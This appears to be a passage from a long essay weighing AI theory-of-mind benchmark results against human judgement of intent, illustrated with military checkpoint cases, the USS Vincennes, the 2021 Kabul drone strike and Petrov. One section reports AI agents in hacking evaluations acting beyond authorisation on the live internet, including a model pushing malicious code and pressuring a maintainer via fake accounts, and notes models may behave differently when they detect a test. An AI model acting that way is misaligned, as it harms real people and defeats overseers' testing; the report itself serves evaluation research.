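*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 8,513 questions in Chinese and English, covering 46 kinds of task. The Llama-2 models of 2023 scored around 50 percent, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max scored above 80 percent. Seven of the tasks are about intention. They include finishing an action that someone tried and failed to complete, telling apart the motives of two people who jointly cause harm, predicting what a person will do next, and understanding hints. One task, with 186 questions, follows the pattern of the powder stories.

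The harm questions should interest a court most. Tong and colleagues list them among the new tasks on which models did markedly worse than on other tasks of the same general type. But that comparison averages all 22 models, including weak ones from 2023, so we can't infer much from it about GPT-5.1.

CogToM reports how often two trained graduate students agreed when answering each question independently, rather than a conventional human score. They agreed on 93 percent of the harm questions, 83 percent of the hinting questions and 77 percent of the questions about what someone would do next. When the students disagreed, at least one of them was wrong, so they averaged at most 88 percent correct on the last group. Some of the questions were faulty, and another reader later corrected or dropped them. GPT-5.1 had drafted most of the questions and proposed the answers, which may have helped it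 when it took the test.

People clearly outperform AI systems on FANToM, a test that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published in 2023. Its questions are about who knows what in small-group conversations that people join or leave partway through. The strictest score gives credit only for answering every question about a given piece of information correctly. By that measure, graduate students scored 87.5 percent and GPT-4 scored 12.3. In a 2026 re-run on a fifth of the question sets, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60. In one of its errors, Claude treated a man who joined late as knowing about something another speaker had described before he arrived.

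The true gap could be smaller, because the re-run used a different grading method and some of the official answers are doubtful. In one conversation, Collin describes his family's New Year tradition while Elena is there. Elena leaves, and when Nina comes in later, Collin greets her as Elena. The question is whether Collin thinks Nina knows about the tradition. The official answer is no, because Nina was not there when he described it. The model answered yes, because Collin seems to have mistaken her for Elena, and this may well be the better answer.

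A model can also answer correctly while being confused about who knows what. Bawatneh and colleagues had models write out what each character in a story believes, then compared these lists with reference lists. In their illustration, Bob doesn't see a ball being moved out of a box. The model correctly says that Bob will look in the box, but it gets wrong what he thinks Alice believes. Since Bob missed the move, he should assume that Alice also thinks the ball is in the box. In some real cases, a model answered every question about a story correctly but wrote that a character knew about something that happened while he was away.

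Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on both measures, with 80.7 percent on ordinary questions and 61.6 out of 100 on the belief lists, where it lost marks for both missing and spurious beliefs. The list score means little by itself. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the reference lists, and it had scored only 73 against lists that people wrote for 21 of the stories. Replacing the model that did the marking also raised scores by 14 to 19 points. Even so, right answers based on wrong beliefs are still a problem for anyone who plans to check a system only by its verdicts.

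After their audit, You and colleagues tested the newest models on stories in which every level of nesting depends on a different event. Answering directly, GPT-6 Sol scored 92 percent at one level, 62 percent at two and 32.5 percent at four, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 69.5, 33 and 16 percent. When all four models in the study could reason before answering, their average at four levels rose from 20 percent to about 60 percent. People scored 33 percent over the whole test and about 9 percent at the two hardest levels, but the human test was a small pilot with three stories, and participants could not look back at the text as the models could.

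| Test | Best model reported | Its score | People's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street and colleagues, statements about minds | GPT-4 | 88.6% | 90.4% (majority answer) |
| CogToM, all tasks | GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, among others | above 80% | none; on intention tasks, two readers agreed 77% to 100% of the time |
| OmniToM, ordinary questions | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.7% | none |
| FANToM, strictest score | GPT-5.5 | 67.4% | 87.5% |
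| You and colleagues, all levels, answering directly | GPT-6 Sol | 56.2% | 33.3% (from memory) |

The test conditions explain some of the differences between rows. People did much better than the models on FANToM and much worse on the nested stories they had to remember. At a checkpoint, a guard or a machine has no transcript to consult and has to work out who saw what.

### Do small changes still break the models?

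Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, responded to Kosinski in 2023 by making small changes to the stories, including the transparent bag. A model that had passed the original versions failed the altered ones. Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average score, because someone who understood the story would not be confused by a transparent bag.

Newer models handle most of these changes. Ullman's stories were public and could have been in the training data, so de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new ones on the same principles for *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. Claude got full marks on ten of the 14 altered stories with reasoning switched on, and on four with it off. In one of these stories, Jake puts toys in a shoebox, labels it "nike shoes" himself and then reads the label. Without reasoning, Claude answered that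 Jake believes the box contains shoes, but it corrected itself when the researchers asked why.

The remaining failures are similar. In one story, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and while he is out, Lin moves it onto a suitcase and leaves. Asked where Adu will look when he gets back, Claude identified this as a classic false-belief problem and chose the chest. But a flower on top of a suitcase is in plain view, so Adu would see it as he came in. Every model in the study, including GPT-5, scored zero on both stories of this type. De Haan and colleagues think the catch is obvious only to someone who pictures the room.

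The study tested only models, and many people reading in a hurry might also say the chest. Without human scores on the altered stories, we can't tell whether they reveal a weakness specific to machines or would trick people too.

There is better evidence that models have trouble judging what people can see. Tong and colleagues included two tasks on how a scene looks from someone else's position, and the models' median accuracy on them was about 20 percent, although human readers nearly always agreed on the answers. GPT-5.1 scored 96 percent on questions about characters' hidden emotions, but only 62 percent on questions about what characters know from what they have seen. The models had to answer without reasoning first, which probably lowered their scores. Even so, judging a driver at a checkpoint depends more on the weaker skill, because whether he could see the signal matters more than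 what emotions he is hiding.

This pattern also helps address the worry that models have memorised the tests. Street and colleagues and de Haan and colleagues both used newly written stories, which the models can't have memorised. But a new story can have a familiar plot. Claude got the flower case wrong after recognising the type of problem, and a system that recognises types will do best on cases that resemble textbook examples, which an attacker has every reason to avoid.

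### Does it matter how the model gets the answer?

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) argue in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* that scores on such tests don't show whether a model has a theory of mind. A person with a theory of mind uses a single model of how beliefs and desires lead to actions, both to predict what people will do and to explain what they have done. If GPT-4o has a similar model, its answers should be consistent with each other, whether or not they match human answers.

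One study tested GPT-4o with a character called Jason, who is standing next to a closed box, with a covered basket 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. GPT-4o read what Jason believed about the contents and which fruit he liked, then predicted which container he would open. Its predictions across all 243 combinations agreed best with a rule-based model of human reasoning that takes account of beliefs, desires and effort, which counts as a pass by the usual standard.

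The researchers then changed the setting to a film festival. The box became a film starting in 5 minutes, the basket a film starting in 90 minutes, and the fruits became the genres action and romance. The logic was the same, but the correlation between GPT-4o's predictions in the two settings was only 0.48. They also gave the model Jason's action and asked what he believed or wanted. Its inferences about beliefs carried over fairly well between settings, with a correlation of 0.78, but the correlation for desires was 0.18. In a last study, Muchovej and colleagues found that, within each setting, the beliefs and desires GPT-4o inferred from an action often would not have led it to predict that action.

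The result for desires is the most troubling one for a guard, but it has limits. The researchers did not test people, who might not be perfectly consistent either. The two settings may also be less alike than their shared logic suggests, since a film fan with a free afternoon might mind an 85-minute wait less than a pointless walk. And all the answers came from one version of GPT-4o in November 2024, before models that reason at length were common. Muchovej and colleagues predict that other models will fail in the same way. De Haan and colleagues offer some support for this, since they think reasoning models have become better at finding solutions that earlier models could already sometimes reach, without acquiring a new kind of social understanding.

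The main reply, from Street and colleagues, is that a model's process may differ from a human one and still count as an ability if it is general and robust enough. That seems right, and it makes much of the dispute measurable. An army could rewrite a case about a driver who ignores a signal as one about a visitor who walks past a hospital desk, keeping the beliefs, desires and drawbacks of each action the same. If the model's judgement changes with the setting, the army can't infer much from its score on drivers about situations it didn't test. People should take both versions too, because they may also judge the hospital visitor more kindly.

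### How far a high score goes

In the powder stories, the writer tells the reader as fact that the woman believed the powder was sugar. In a courtroom, the two sides usually dispute what she believed, and she may be lying. A model could judge every story correctly and still be unable to tell whether she is.

Courts also need to know what someone believed at a particular moment in the past, which is a separate difficulty. A driver who has just survived a shooting, for example, knows a great deal that he didn't know when he failed to brake. Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026), in *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, tested six older or smaller models on conversations in which someone changes their mind, such as a customer who assumes that a restaurant takes same-day bookings and then learns that it requires 24 hours' notice. The models were fairly good at identifying what the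 person believed now but much worse at identifying what they had believed before.

Story tests also contain a far higher share of people who mean harm than road traffic does. Suppose a model got 95 percent of the harm stories right and was equally accurate with both attackers and innocent drivers at the checkpoint with 1 attacker in 5,000 cars. Only about 0.4 percent of the drivers it flagged would be attackers. In a hinting test, every story contains a hint, so a model that infers hidden meanings everywhere will score well.

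Answers to questions are a limited guide even to general social skill. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* tested whether models could plan actions that would give other people particular beliefs.

GPT-5 completed about 80 percent of the tasks in this 2026 evaluation, more than the human participants did. Its wrong answers on a matching set of questions did not predict which plans would fail.

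The scores do support a more modest use. After a shooting, an investigator could give a model the written statements and ask for innocent explanations that nobody has considered, such as a road sign that wasn't visible from the driver's lane. Even if the suggestion is wrong, checking it takes only a short trip to the road, and it might change the finding.

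## Does the ability hold when an AI must act, watch or face deception?

An investigator who asks a model whether a driver could have seen a road sign has already identified the relevant question. A machine doing a guard's job would have to think of such questions unprompted, as a guard does. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models do this. Models wrote 3,600 two-sentence stories, and the study kept the 1,147 that three human checkers all accepted. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The models being tested then answer three questions: whether Mary is likely to know about the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report them, and, if she paid, whether that was reasonable.

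She can't see through the can, so the correct answers are no, pay, and yes. Each question has two options, so random guessing would score 50 percent on average.

| Model | Does she know? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview (2024) | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
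| GPT-5 (2025) | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

GPT-4o's score of 15 percent on a two-way question is too far below the 50 percent expected from guessing to be bad luck. It nearly always recognised that people like Mary could not know about the problem, but then usually called them unreasonable for acting normally, because it judged them by what the reader knows. *Graham v. Connor* forbids American courts to use hindsight against a police officer, and a defendant has at least as much to lose from it. Gu and colleagues imagine an AI judge trying Alice, whose husband dies after she packs him a lunch with carrots that turn out to carry E. coli. A judge that made the models' mistake would treat her as if she had known about the contamination.

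The wording could partly explain the low scores, since "reasonable" might mean "wise, given all the facts". But Gu and colleagues tried several wordings on three of the models, and none scored above 30 percent. They also had people answer the questions for 50 of the stories, and people's accuracy fell much less from the first question to the third than the models' did. The checkers had already thrown out every story that any of them found doubtful, which must have raised the human score.

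The 2024 results are old, but the problem lasted at least until GPT-5, the newest model in the study. GPT-5 did worse on both of the harder questions than o1-preview, a model almost a year older. Later models may have closed the gap, but that would need testing, because a near-perfect score on the first question has been a poor predictor of performance on the third.

Simple prompts brought out most of the missing ability. When the researchers showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet its own answer to the first question, its score rose to 97 percent on the second and 84 percent on the third. When they added an instruction to think carefully about what each person is aware of, all three models they tried averaged about 95 percent or better. Telling a model only to think step by step helped much less. In one story, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and GPT-4o reasoned at some length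 that her neighbour would keep away because of the snake.

Designers of a checkpoint system could build in such a reminder, so that the system checks whether each driver could see the signal, but this would cover only the facts they thought of beforehand. The mould story contains only one fact that Mary might not know, and the reminder in the experiment named it, whereas on a real road there are dozens of facts a driver might not know.

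### Giving other people beliefs

A guard also has to act on what a driver believes and sometimes change it, for example by waving a second, clearer signal to try to convince him that he must stop. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* tested this kind of skill with the same problems in two forms. In the question form, a model reads a story and answers questions about where people and things are and what the characters believe. In the action form, the model gets those beliefs as goals and has to bring them about by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms. For instance, to leave Liam with a false belief about where the coffee machine is, it sends him out of the kitchen and then moves the machine.

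On the 440 problems that involved a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the questions right 81 percent of the time but carried out the plan only 48 percent of the time. GPT-5, a model of about the same age, scored 77 percent on the questions and 80 percent on the plans, so it showed no such gap on average. It completed 82 percent of the plans whose questions it had answered correctly and 73 percent of those whose questions it had got wrong.

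None of the other five models beat the 40 human participants, all of whom had first passed two easy screening tasks. People were also more consistent than GPT-5 when the researchers set the same problems in a government building, a hospital, a hotel, a military base and a wedding reception, a change that should not affect the logic. The standard deviation of success rates across these settings was about 1 percentage point for people and nearly 5 for GPT-5. Unlike the people a guard may face, the characters always went where the player sent them and never tried to mislead anyone.

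### Opponents who adapt

Attackers can watch a checkpoint and learn what the guards look for. In the earlier figures, 90 percent of attackers and 2 percent of innocent drivers ignored the signal to stop. If attackers notice that this gives them away and only 10 percent still do it, the likelihood ratio drops from 45 to 5. With 1 attacker in 5,000 cars, an ignored signal then means a 0.1 percent chance of an attack, down from 0.9 percent. Guards therefore have to keep working out what attackers expect them to look for.

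Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested this with two games in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*. They compared 251 people with 2,099 "agents", which were separate runs of GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash. That many runs make the averages precise, but the results cover only these four models under a few sets of instructions.

The first was an inspection game with 150 rounds. In each round, the player, as an employee, chose whether to work or shirk, while the employer chose whether to inspect. The employer was a program that tracked how often the player worked and accounted for how its own past inspections would affect the player's expectations. A player who settled into a habit would lose points to it. Some of the models played normally, and others had to predict the employer's choice before making their own.

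| Player | Points per round | Points per round when predicting first |
|---|---|---|
| People | about 27 | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |

GPT-5 did about as well as people, and so did GPT-4.1 when it predicted first. The other combinations did worse. When DeepSeek did not predict first, it shirked in almost 99 percent of rounds, so an employer who kept track would soon notice.

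The second game was rock-paper-scissors, with 40 rounds against each of three programs. The simplest did not model the player's reasoning, the next modeled it to one level, and the last also allowed for the player's attempts to predict it. Each person played all three programs, and each run of a model played one. A win added one point and a loss subtracted one. GPT-5 scored above the human average against every program. As the programs became more sophisticated, people's scores fell slightly, DeepSeek's fell about seven times as steeply, and GPT-5's rose.

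The test conditions gave the models an important advantage. People had four seconds for each choice in the first game and three in the second, and had to remember what had happened. The models had no time limit, and each prompt listed the last ten rounds. Sohail and colleagues acknowledge that equal conditions would make the comparison stronger. At a checkpoint, a machine would have the same few seconds as a guard to judge an approaching car, so a fair test for that job would set a time limit for both.

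In the first game, predicting the employer's choice raised every model's score, but only GPT-4.1 predicted better than chance. DeepSeek's predictions were no better than coin tosses, and Gemini's were worse. Across the groups, players who switched more often between working and shirking tended to earn more. The extra step may therefore have helped partly by breaking habits, which doesn't require understanding the other player, just as a checkpoint can benefit from searching cars at random without understanding the drivers.

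In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) separated the two abilities using hide-and-seek with two hiding places. The seeker wins if both players pick the same place; otherwise the hider wins. The opponents were again programs, so the researchers knew the exact probability each program assigned to GPT-5.4 picking each place. They asked GPT-5.4 to estimate these probabilities from the record of play. Its estimates had a mean squared error of 0.027, about twice the 0.013 it would have got by answering "50 percent" every time. Over 54 decisions, giving it the correct probabilities instead raised the share in which it made the best available choice from 67 percent to 96 percent.

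This looks like the reverse of SimpleToM, where models knew what Mary believed but failed to use it. Mary's ignorance follows from one everyday fact about cans, and the hard part is remembering that her ignorance matters. Hide-and-seek is hard because the model must infer the opponent's expectation from a string of moves, though using it is then trivial. A guard faces both problems, the first with confused drivers and the second with attackers who have been watching.

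No people took part in the hide-and-seek study, so GPT-5.4's poor estimates may be no worse than a person's. These opponents could also only choose between two or three moves, whereas a human attacker can hide his intent by bringing his children, smiling and asking the guard for directions.

### What the system sees

The tests so far gave the models text in which someone had already chosen what to mention. *MovieGraph-ToM* (Wei, Ni and colleagues, 2026) comes somewhat closer to watching, with about 65,000 questions drawn from 30 feature films. Roughly 16 percent are about recognising intentions, and under 3 percent are about spotting deception. For questions with images, the model gets up to five still frames and a passage of the screenplay. Models often picked the right answer but could not explain it coherently, and their accuracy fell sharply on multiple-choice questions with well-made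 wrong options.

Films are an easy test of reading people, because actors and directors try to show the audience what a character wants, and the screenplay often describes the action. Another limitation is that five stills give little information about whether a car is slowing down. The reference answers are also open to question because Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models tested, proposed the material behind them, although other models and sometimes human experts checked it.

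Before a system can interpret a movement, it has to see it correctly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reported results in November for 18 recent models on 544 easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, while people averaged 90.8 percent on the subset they took. The researchers had chosen questions that at least one model had got wrong and at least three in four people had got right, so it is impressive that the best models still scored higher.

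The models did less well when they had to be right every time. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would answer all four correctly on four tries each. The top five averaged 86 percent. That is lower than 97 percent but much higher than it would be if the errors were independent, because a model with a 3 percent chance of error on each try would get all 16 tries right only 61 percent of the time. The errors must therefore cluster on particular questions. Having the same model look at a picture again is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because a model that misjudged a picture once will probably misjudge it again.

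We can't say whether people are more consistent, because nobody asked them the same question repeatedly. Four different people all answered correctly on 63 percent of the questions, but that measures disagreement between people rather than how often one person would change their answer.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the models' wrong answers, although only 58 percent of the questions included a picture. Extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which tested current models on a larger set of 2,876 visual questions that ordinary people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses.

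Even a low rate of these errors matters a great deal when the object sought is rare. Suppose 1 driver in 10,000 is holding a gun and 1 in 10 is holding a phone. In a million cars, a system that spots every gun but mistakes one phone in a thousand for a gun would report 200 guns, half of which would be phones. The best models got 2 to 4 percent of Kelly and colleagues' questions wrong on a single try, and those questions used still pictures and had no deadline. A system built and trained to spot guns might do far better, but its makers would have to test it in rain, in glare and through dirty windscreens.

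### Recognising that it can't tell

Some drivers' intentions are impossible to judge from what the guard can see, and a guard who realises this can signal again. On the most dangerous road in the earlier example, signalling again cut the expected loss from 0.41 lives per car to 0.16, but a system that treated every judgement as certain would never do it.

A count of wrong answers doesn't show how readily a system admits ignorance. Suppose one model answers 90 percent of a set of factual questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 60 percent of the rest instead of admitting it doesn't know. Another answers 40 percent correctly and guesses wrongly on 10 percent of the rest. Both give wrong answers to 6 percent of the questions.

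Both models give wrong answers to 6 percent of all the questions. The second warns its user about most of the questions it can't answer, but the first warns about fewer than half of its own. The second model's warnings would be more useful to a guard who has to decide when to signal again, even though the first answers far more questions correctly.

It is easier to admit having forgotten a date than to judge how uncertain to be about a stranger. In the hide-and-seek study, GPT-5.4 would have done better by reporting total uncertainty about its opponent than it did with its actual estimates. A low rate of guessing on factual questions therefore doesn't show that a system's probabilities about drivers are accurate. An army would need to check those directly, by testing whether about 13 in 100 of the drivers given a 13 percent chance of being attackers turn out to be attackers.

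### What a model says and what it does

A model can understand a situation well and still act badly in it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, may have found an example in July 2026 while measuring how well AI agents could hack. AISI's *Incident Report* says it had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters. It had not told them to stay off the internet, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

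In 122 attempts at two challenges, AISI found 19 instances of agents taking unauthorised actions on the live internet, some aimed at real people and organisations. The software developer Simon Willison quotes these figures from AISI's technical report. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The attempt failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three other incidents, in which Claude models got into real computer systems after a mistake in an outside company's test set-up left the models connected to the internet.

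On 23 October AISI published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why Mythos 5 pursued the attack. Whatever the reason, good answers to questions about harm would not have ruled out such conduct.

Several things could explain why a model condemns an action when asked about it but then does it. Asking whether an attack is harmful makes the harm the only thing the model has to consider. During a task, the model is working towards a goal, and the harm may never come up, just as Mary's ignorance never came up when models judged her shopping. Training may also contribute, if it rewards a model for sensible answers to ethical questions and, separately, for finishing difficult tasks by whatever means work.

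A model may also mistake a real situation for a test. AISI said in August that it was uncertain how far Mythos 5 had recognised that it was acting against real people. If the model thought the whole thing was an exercise, it could condemn real attacks when asked and still act as it did without contradicting itself. That explanation would reflect better on the model, but it would not help the maintainer, or a driver at a checkpoint whom a machine mistook for part of a drill.

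Whichever of these explanations is right, a system's stated judgements are weak evidence of how it will act. A system that correctly answers a hundred questions about when a guard may shoot has shown that it knows the rules. To find out whether it follows them, testers have to give it a checkpoint to run and a goal that conflicts with the rules, then record what it does. Armies have the same problem with recruits, who can pass a written exam on the rules of engagement and then break them.

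Even records of a model's conduct can be misleading, because a model that detects a test may behave differently than it would at a real checkpoint.

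## How well do people judge intent under pressure, and how are they tested?

Tests of people have a similar weakness, because a police officer in a simulator knows that nobody will die. But most of the data on human judgment comes from simulators and laboratory tasks. Heller accuses critics of imagining an ideal soldier. Psychologists have measured how far real people fall short of that ideal, though mostly on tasks that only partly test how well they judge intent.

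### Spotting a liar

An attacker who stops at a checkpoint will probably lie about where he is going. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled research in which 24,483 people without training or equipment judged whether strangers were lying. They were right 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They recognised 61 percent of the truths but only 47 percent of the lies.

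In other words, they suspected 47 percent of the liars and 39 percent of the honest people. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, compared with 45 for the ignored signal in the earlier example, so a guard's feeling that a driver is lying should hardly change his mind. Bond and DePaulo also found that people look more deceptive when they badly want to be believed, as an innocent driver facing a rifle surely does.

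*Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011) reports that people barely differ in their ability to detect lies, and that accuracy varies little from one setting to another. *Lie defectives*, in Science News, reports that in a later analysis by Bond and DePaulo, the best individual score was about 75 percent, no better than the luckiest guesser would have managed, and experienced judges had no advantage. An army therefore has little reason to test how well each guard detects lies, since it can assume he is about as bad at it as everyone else.

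Most of the liars in this research were students talking on video about their opinions or something they had seen, and the judges usually couldn't question them. A guard who asks a driver which way he came, and knows that the road he names is closed, may do much better, though he would be doing so by checking a fact rather than by reading the driver's face.

### Guns, phones and knives

*Across the Thin Blue Line* (Correll, Park and colleagues, 2007) compared 237 American police officers with 127 people recruited at Denver's motor vehicle offices. Participants saw a man on a screen holding either a gun or something harmless, such as a wallet or a phone, and had 850 milliseconds to press "shoot" or "don't shoot". Officers and civilians together chose wrongly on 4.7 percent of trials and ran out of time on another 4.8 percent. When the researchers cut the limit to 630 milliseconds for a smaller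 group, wrong choices rose to 16 percent.

The officers were clearly better than the civilians. Average scores for sensitivity and readiness to shoot imply that, when they answered within the shorter time limit, officers shot roughly 15 percent of the unarmed men and civilians shot roughly 32 percent. But players were told that every armed man was an imminent threat, so they only had to recognise an object, not judge what the man intended. Half the men were armed, far more than on a real street. The scoring also made it worth shooting once a gun seemed one-third likely, because players lost twice as many points for letting a gunman go as for shooting an unarmed man.

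In a test by Correll and colleagues, equal numbers of Black and White men held guns, so race did not indicate who was armed. Civilians were still more ready to shoot Black men. Police officers showed less or none of this bias in their decisions, but they too were slower to decide not to shoot an unarmed Black man than an unarmed White one.

Later studies found conflicting patterns. *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot* found fewer errors with unarmed Black men than with unarmed White men. In *Pulling away from the trigger*, race made no difference for unarmed men, but participants shot armed Black men more often than armed White men. A German experiment with 208 officers and 237 civilians, *Police officers' prejudice and distrust towards racialized groups* (2026), found that both groups identified armed men faster and more accurately when the men looked Arab.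 The police were about as biased as the civilians, so the Denver finding that officers control the bias better may not hold everywhere.

*A Reasonable Officer* (Baldwin, Bennell and colleagues, 2022) came closer to testing judgements of intent. The researchers sent 122 Canadian officers, one at a time, into a mock flat with actors. In the scenario, a man who has been drinking picks up a knife, holds it to his own throat and threatens suicide. He eventually throws it down, then pulls out a gun and starts shooting. Once the officer has shot him, a bystander quickly pulls out a phone, points it at the officer and says he is filming.

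Twenty-five officers, about one in five, shot the bystander. Fourteen shot the man with the knife while he was threatening only himself, and five of them made both mistakes. The knife scenario is the better test of intent, because everyone could see the weapon and officers had to judge whom he meant to hurt. Officers with more training scored higher overall but were more likely to shoot the man while he was threatening only himself. With only 14 cases, that finding could easily change in a larger study. Neither training nor years of service predicted who would shoot the bystander.

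Baldwin and colleagues designed the scene to provoke mistakes, so one in five is not the rate on patrol. They didn't run a calm version, so it is hard to say how much of the problem was due to stress. By contrast, in *Blended police firearms training improves performance in shoot/don't shoot scenarios* (Olma, Sutter and Sülzenbrück, 2024), none of the 52 German police cadets wrongly shot anyone in the video scenes. Human error rates depend heavily on the choice of scenes, so comparing people with a machine means little unless both face the same ones.

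### Fatigue, fear and time

Mental fatigue can harm a soldier's decisions without harming his aim. In *Prior Mental Fatigue Impairs Marksmanship Decision Performance*, Head, Tenan and colleagues (2017) had 20 infantry soldiers fire live rounds at pop-up targets marked with white lines that meant either "shoot" or "hold fire". Before shooting, the soldiers spent 49 minutes watching a film about trains on one day and pressing a button for every digit except 3 on another. They made decision errors 32 percent of the time after the film and 48 percent after the button task, but their shots were just as accurate. Four in five targets called for a shot, so many of the errors were probably soldiers firing out of habit rather than misjudging the target.

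Fear seems to work differently. In *Shoot or don't shoot*, 36 police officers took a video test in which a cannon could fire small plastic bullets back at them, and they were more inclined to shoot when anxious. In *Neural Dynamics of Shooting Decisions and the Switch from Freeze to Fight*, people under threat of an electric shock did better when their opponent drew a gun but, in the larger of two experiments, worse when he drew a phone. The threat seems to have made them readier to shoot rather than worse at seeing what he held. *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*, a study of military personnel, found that the threat of a shock did not change how well they told friend from foe, though they decided sooner and felt less confident. Unclear images made them worse at telling the two apart.

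These results suggest that, in the earlier formula, fear acts mostly like a change in *A* and *H*, the harms the guard is weighing, while dust and darkness make *p*, his estimate of the chance that the driver is an attacker, less accurate. Better cameras would help with that estimate but not with the effects of fear.

Time pressure can also make waiting for proof dangerous. *Shoot or Don't Shoot*, a paper on training cadets, cites an experiment in which suspects with a gun pointed at the ground took 360 milliseconds on average to raise it and fire. Officers who were already aiming at them took 380 milliseconds to shoot back. An officer who waits for the gun to move may therefore fire too late, so he has to predict the attack. Heller says a machine can wait for a revealing act, but this is much harder for a person. But the same paper cites research showing that Norwegian police tend to hold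 fire in real confrontations until an attack begins, so people may be more restrained on duty than in a laboratory.

### Friendly fire is not an error rate

People who want a figure from real wars often cite friendly fire, which supposedly causes 10 to 24 percent of American battle deaths. The upper figure comes from the 1991 Gulf War, when American forces killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in battle. It is accurate, but it measures the share of deaths caused by friendly fire, not how often decisions to fire were wrong. The share was high partly because Iraqi forces killed so few Americans. Had they killed ten times as many, the same 35 deaths would have been 3 percent of the total.

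Many of these deaths also involve no judgement about intent, such as when a shell falls short or a pilot has the wrong coordinates. A gunner who fires on a blurred shape at night may have misidentified the tank, but if he knew whose it was, he would not doubt its crew's intentions. The figure also leaves out civilians, who are the people a checkpoint guard is most likely to shoot by mistake.

### The airliner and the white Corolla

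On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late. The Iranian air force also used the airport and had recently moved F-14 fighters there. A sailor checking the plane's identification signal reported a military code, which the Navy's investigators concluded he had probably picked up from another aircraft on the ground. A sailor checking the airline timetable overlooked the flight listing, and the crew reported the plane as an F-14.

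The crew then interpreted everything else in that light. They sent repeated warnings and got no answer, which would be suspicious if the pilot were flying a fighter. But most of the warnings went out on a military frequency that an airliner could not receive, and the rest did not make clear which plane they were for. Some sailors reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and speeding up, but the ship's own recordings showed it climbing steadily. About seven minutes after take-off, Captain Will Rogers fired two missiles, and all 290 people on the plane died.

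The crew misidentified the plane and therefore misjudged its pilot's intent. The plane's silence looked sinister mainly because of this mistake, which probably also influenced the report that it was descending, so the signs of an attack were less independent than Rogers may have thought. The investigators blamed stress and an unconscious distortion of the data. The crew also had reason to be afraid, since an Iraqi jet had killed 37 sailors on the USS *Stark* the year before.

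American observers watched a driver in Kabul by drone for eight hours and still mistook him for an attacker. On 26 August 2021 a suicide bomber at the city's airport had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans. Three days later, after intelligence warnings of another attack involving a white Toyota Corolla, American drones began following one. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. He stopped near a building that the Americans linked to Islamic State, drove colleagues around the city and loaded containers into the car. The observers believed the containers held explosives, but they held water that he was taking home. A missile hit the car in his family's courtyard, killing him and nine others, seven of them children.

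In this case the observers identified the vehicle correctly but misjudged the driver's purpose. White Corollas are extremely common in Kabul, and an aid worker is at least as likely as a bomber to spend a day collecting people and loading containers. Such errands have a likelihood ratio of about 1 or less, so seeing more of them should not have raised the observers' suspicion. The Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, attributed the mistake to confirmation bias and poor communication, and found no violation of the law of war. He recommended assigning someone in the room to challenge the prevailing view. Extra hours would have helped the crew of the *Vincennes*, but they did not help here because the observers used them to collect evidence that was consistent with either an aid worker or a bomber.

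### What Petrov's doubt shows

Human doubt has also prevented disasters. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, suggests that people who want a human in charge of nuclear weapons are picturing someone like Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer. On 26 September 1983, Petrov was on duty near Moscow when a new satellite warning system reported an American missile launch, followed by four more. He thought a country starting a nuclear war would launch hundreds of missiles, since five would leave its enemy able to hit back. Ground radar showed nothing, and he did not fully trust the new system. He reported the warning as a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds, which the system misidentified as missile launches.

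This was good inverse planning, because Petrov asked what someone with that goal would do and saw that the evidence didn't fit. But an officer who dismissed every alarm would have made the same decision. In December 1941, radar in Hawaii picked up a large group of Japanese planes on their way to Pearl Harbor. An American lieutenant, Kermit Tyler, heard about the aircraft but assumed they were American bombers due that morning and told the operators not to worry.

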